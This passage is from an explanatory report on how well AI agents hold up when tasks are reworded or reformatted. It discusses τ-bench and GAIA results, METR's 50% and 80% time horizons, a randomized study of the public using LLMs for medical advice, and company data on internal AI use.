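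| Instructions | A customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" | Most frontier models coped on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA |

The second row is the closest match to the changed parameters in earlier sections, because the agent follows the same procedure and only the way information is written in the database differs. Agents handled this well, whereas GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points when Beger and colleagues replaced ARC's digits with punctuation. One likely reason is that a field's new name still describes its contents, while an ampersand has no obvious connection to a colour.

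The format changes also covered only part of what agents meet in practice. Rabanser and colleagues used the middle of three strengths, so they did not shorten field names to abbreviations like "flt_no". They did not test a reorganized database or a new version of a company's software, both common reasons that real systems break. They capped the robustness ratio at 1, so chance can lower a model's score but cannot raise it above 1. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, small differences between models mean little. They also used only one harness for each benchmark, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can matter.

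Paraphrases may have hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench because GAIA's tasks are more open-ended. An agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may search for the wrong thing and build on that mistake for the rest of the task, whereas a reworded τ-bench request still leads to the same few actions, such as cancelling a booking.

#### Has reliability improved?

Rabanser and colleagues also combined their measures into one reliability score. Across 24 months of model releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, even though accuracy improved greatly. They conclude that better models are not automatically dependable.

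The combined score is a poor guide to robustness, though. It also covers whether an agent takes the same steps in the same order, whether its costs vary, and how well it judges its own chances of success. Two of the three robustness measures had little room to rise because most models already scored near the maximum. The separate result on repeated runs is stronger evidence that dependability has lagged.

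This seems to conflict with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' finding that models become robust on tasks they have mastered. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but say that agents are still far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. The two findings are compatible if mastering a task makes a model robust on it and agents have not yet mastered this kind of work.

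Consistency matters more when nobody checks an agent's work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful to a programmer who reviews its code, but when a customer-service agent issues refunds on its own, nobody catches the 10% it gets wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers set a minimum result for each measure before any runs begin, and keep the measures separate so that a good result on one can't hide a bad result on another.

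### METR's two time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely quoted measure that also separates frequent success from dependable success. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an agent. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it is 80%.

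The two can be far apart. In February 2026, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. (METR corrected an error in its calculations the following month, so these figures are approximate.) The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. A value of about 0.53 for *b* reproduces both of Claude Opus 4.6's horizons.

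The curve would put the 99% horizon at about nine seconds, but there are too few tasks to support that number. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks at every level of length. The whole set has only about 230, according to a March note in which METR (2026) examines its modelling choices. Even the 80% horizon is not a fully separate measurement. Because the curve has just two adjustable numbers, a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

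#### Difficulty or inconsistency?

An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but this figure doesn't show whether the agent always solves the same half or has an even chance on each task. ARC scores have the same limitation.

METR's data on GPT-5 fall in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we split the variance as Brittlebench does, inconsistency accounts for at most about a third of it, and differences between tasks account for the rest. GPT-5 may still sometimes fail some of the tasks it solved every time. METR runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would pass all six 53% of the time.

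The time a task takes people is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

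Because of this variation in difficulty, the 80% horizon depends on whether it is calculated for tasks of average difficulty for their length or for tasks picked at random. According to a LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the horizon for random tasks is roughly ten times shorter because a few very hard tasks pull down the success rate. A manager deciding what to hand over to an agent can't choose only average tasks, so the shorter figure is more useful.

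None of this directly tests robustness to changed parameters, because METR gives the agent each task in the same form every time. METR could test this directly by renaming the files or changing the data format in each task and running it again.

Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. METR reported in a January note that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

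In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an updated evaluation for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Models kept improving at work that a program can check, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are different tasks, not altered versions of familiar ones, so the results are evidence about how far skill carries over to other work.

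### A medical experiment with real users

In the tests described so far, a program or a researcher decided what to change, but real users change things in ways nobody planned. Bean, Payne and colleagues published a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. (Bean also led the review of benchmark design discussed earlier.) The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations to act out. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

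Each participant had to list the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or were in a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

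When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
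| Model or user mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The models were less accurate at choosing the right course of action, doing so 56.3% of the time on average when working alone. People using the models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

#### What did the model cause?

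The table shows an average loss of about 26 points between the model working alone and the conversation, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the user's final answer.

Users caused part of the first loss by leaving out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A model can't take into account a symptom it isn't given, so these omissions aren't evidence that its medical reasoning is fragile. But a doctor would ask about missing symptoms, and a model meant for patients arguably should too.

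Some errors came from the models. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In another, it recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In the clearest sign of fragility, two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages but got different advice. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. This resembles a paraphrase test, but one pair of messages can't show how common the problem is. Either user might also have got different advice by resending the same message.

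Both users and models contributed to the second loss. Users often ignored correct suggestions, but the models made them hard to recognize. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

The study does not isolate robustness in the sense used for grids and sums, because the model received less information about the same medical case, which makes the task harder. Researchers could measure that effect by giving the users' messages to doctors. If the doctors also missed the condition, the messages were inadequate, but if they found it or asked the right question, the failure lay with the models.

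All three models are old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. The participants were also acting out an illness, so they had no real symptoms to describe and no real reason to worry.

#### Could a simpler test have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests that are easier to run would have revealed the problem. First, they gave the models 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models' scores had little relation to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

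The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. Their choices were also too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. τ-bench also relies on simulated customers, so an agent that copes with its reworded requests might still struggle with real people.

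### Evidence from inside companies

Records of everyday work avoid the artificial setting, but they are difficult to interpret. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI with forecasts from the original *AI 2027* scenario, which predicts very rapid progress, and from extensions of METR's trend. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could handle with an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than these forecasts implied.

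Naam concludes that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. That is plausible and agrees with METR's own finding about messy tasks. But the comparison is with forecasts, so it partly shows that the forecasts were too optimistic. Staff may also give a better model harder work, which would keep its success rate down even as it improved. The data don't show what happens when only one feature of a task changes. A company could find out from its own records by comparing an agent's success rate before and after a software update that changed a data format but not the work.

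### Do abstract reasoning scores predict robustness in use?

None of these studies tested its models on abstract puzzles, so they can't show whether a model with a higher ARC score copes better with change in real work. The medical experiment comes closest, because it compares benchmark scores with the results real users got with the same models. But the benchmark, MedQA, mainly tests medical knowledge, so its failure to predict those results doesn't mean a reasoning benchmark would fail too.

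The 15 models in Rabanser and colleagues' study could be used to test whether ARC scores predict robustness, since ARC Prize has published scores for several of them. With only 15 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant. The models also span more than two years of releases, which could inflate the correlation, as it can between benchmarks. A fair comparison would use models released at about the same time and include a knowledge benchmark. If ARC scores predicted robustness no better than knowledge scores did, they would be evidence only of general capability.
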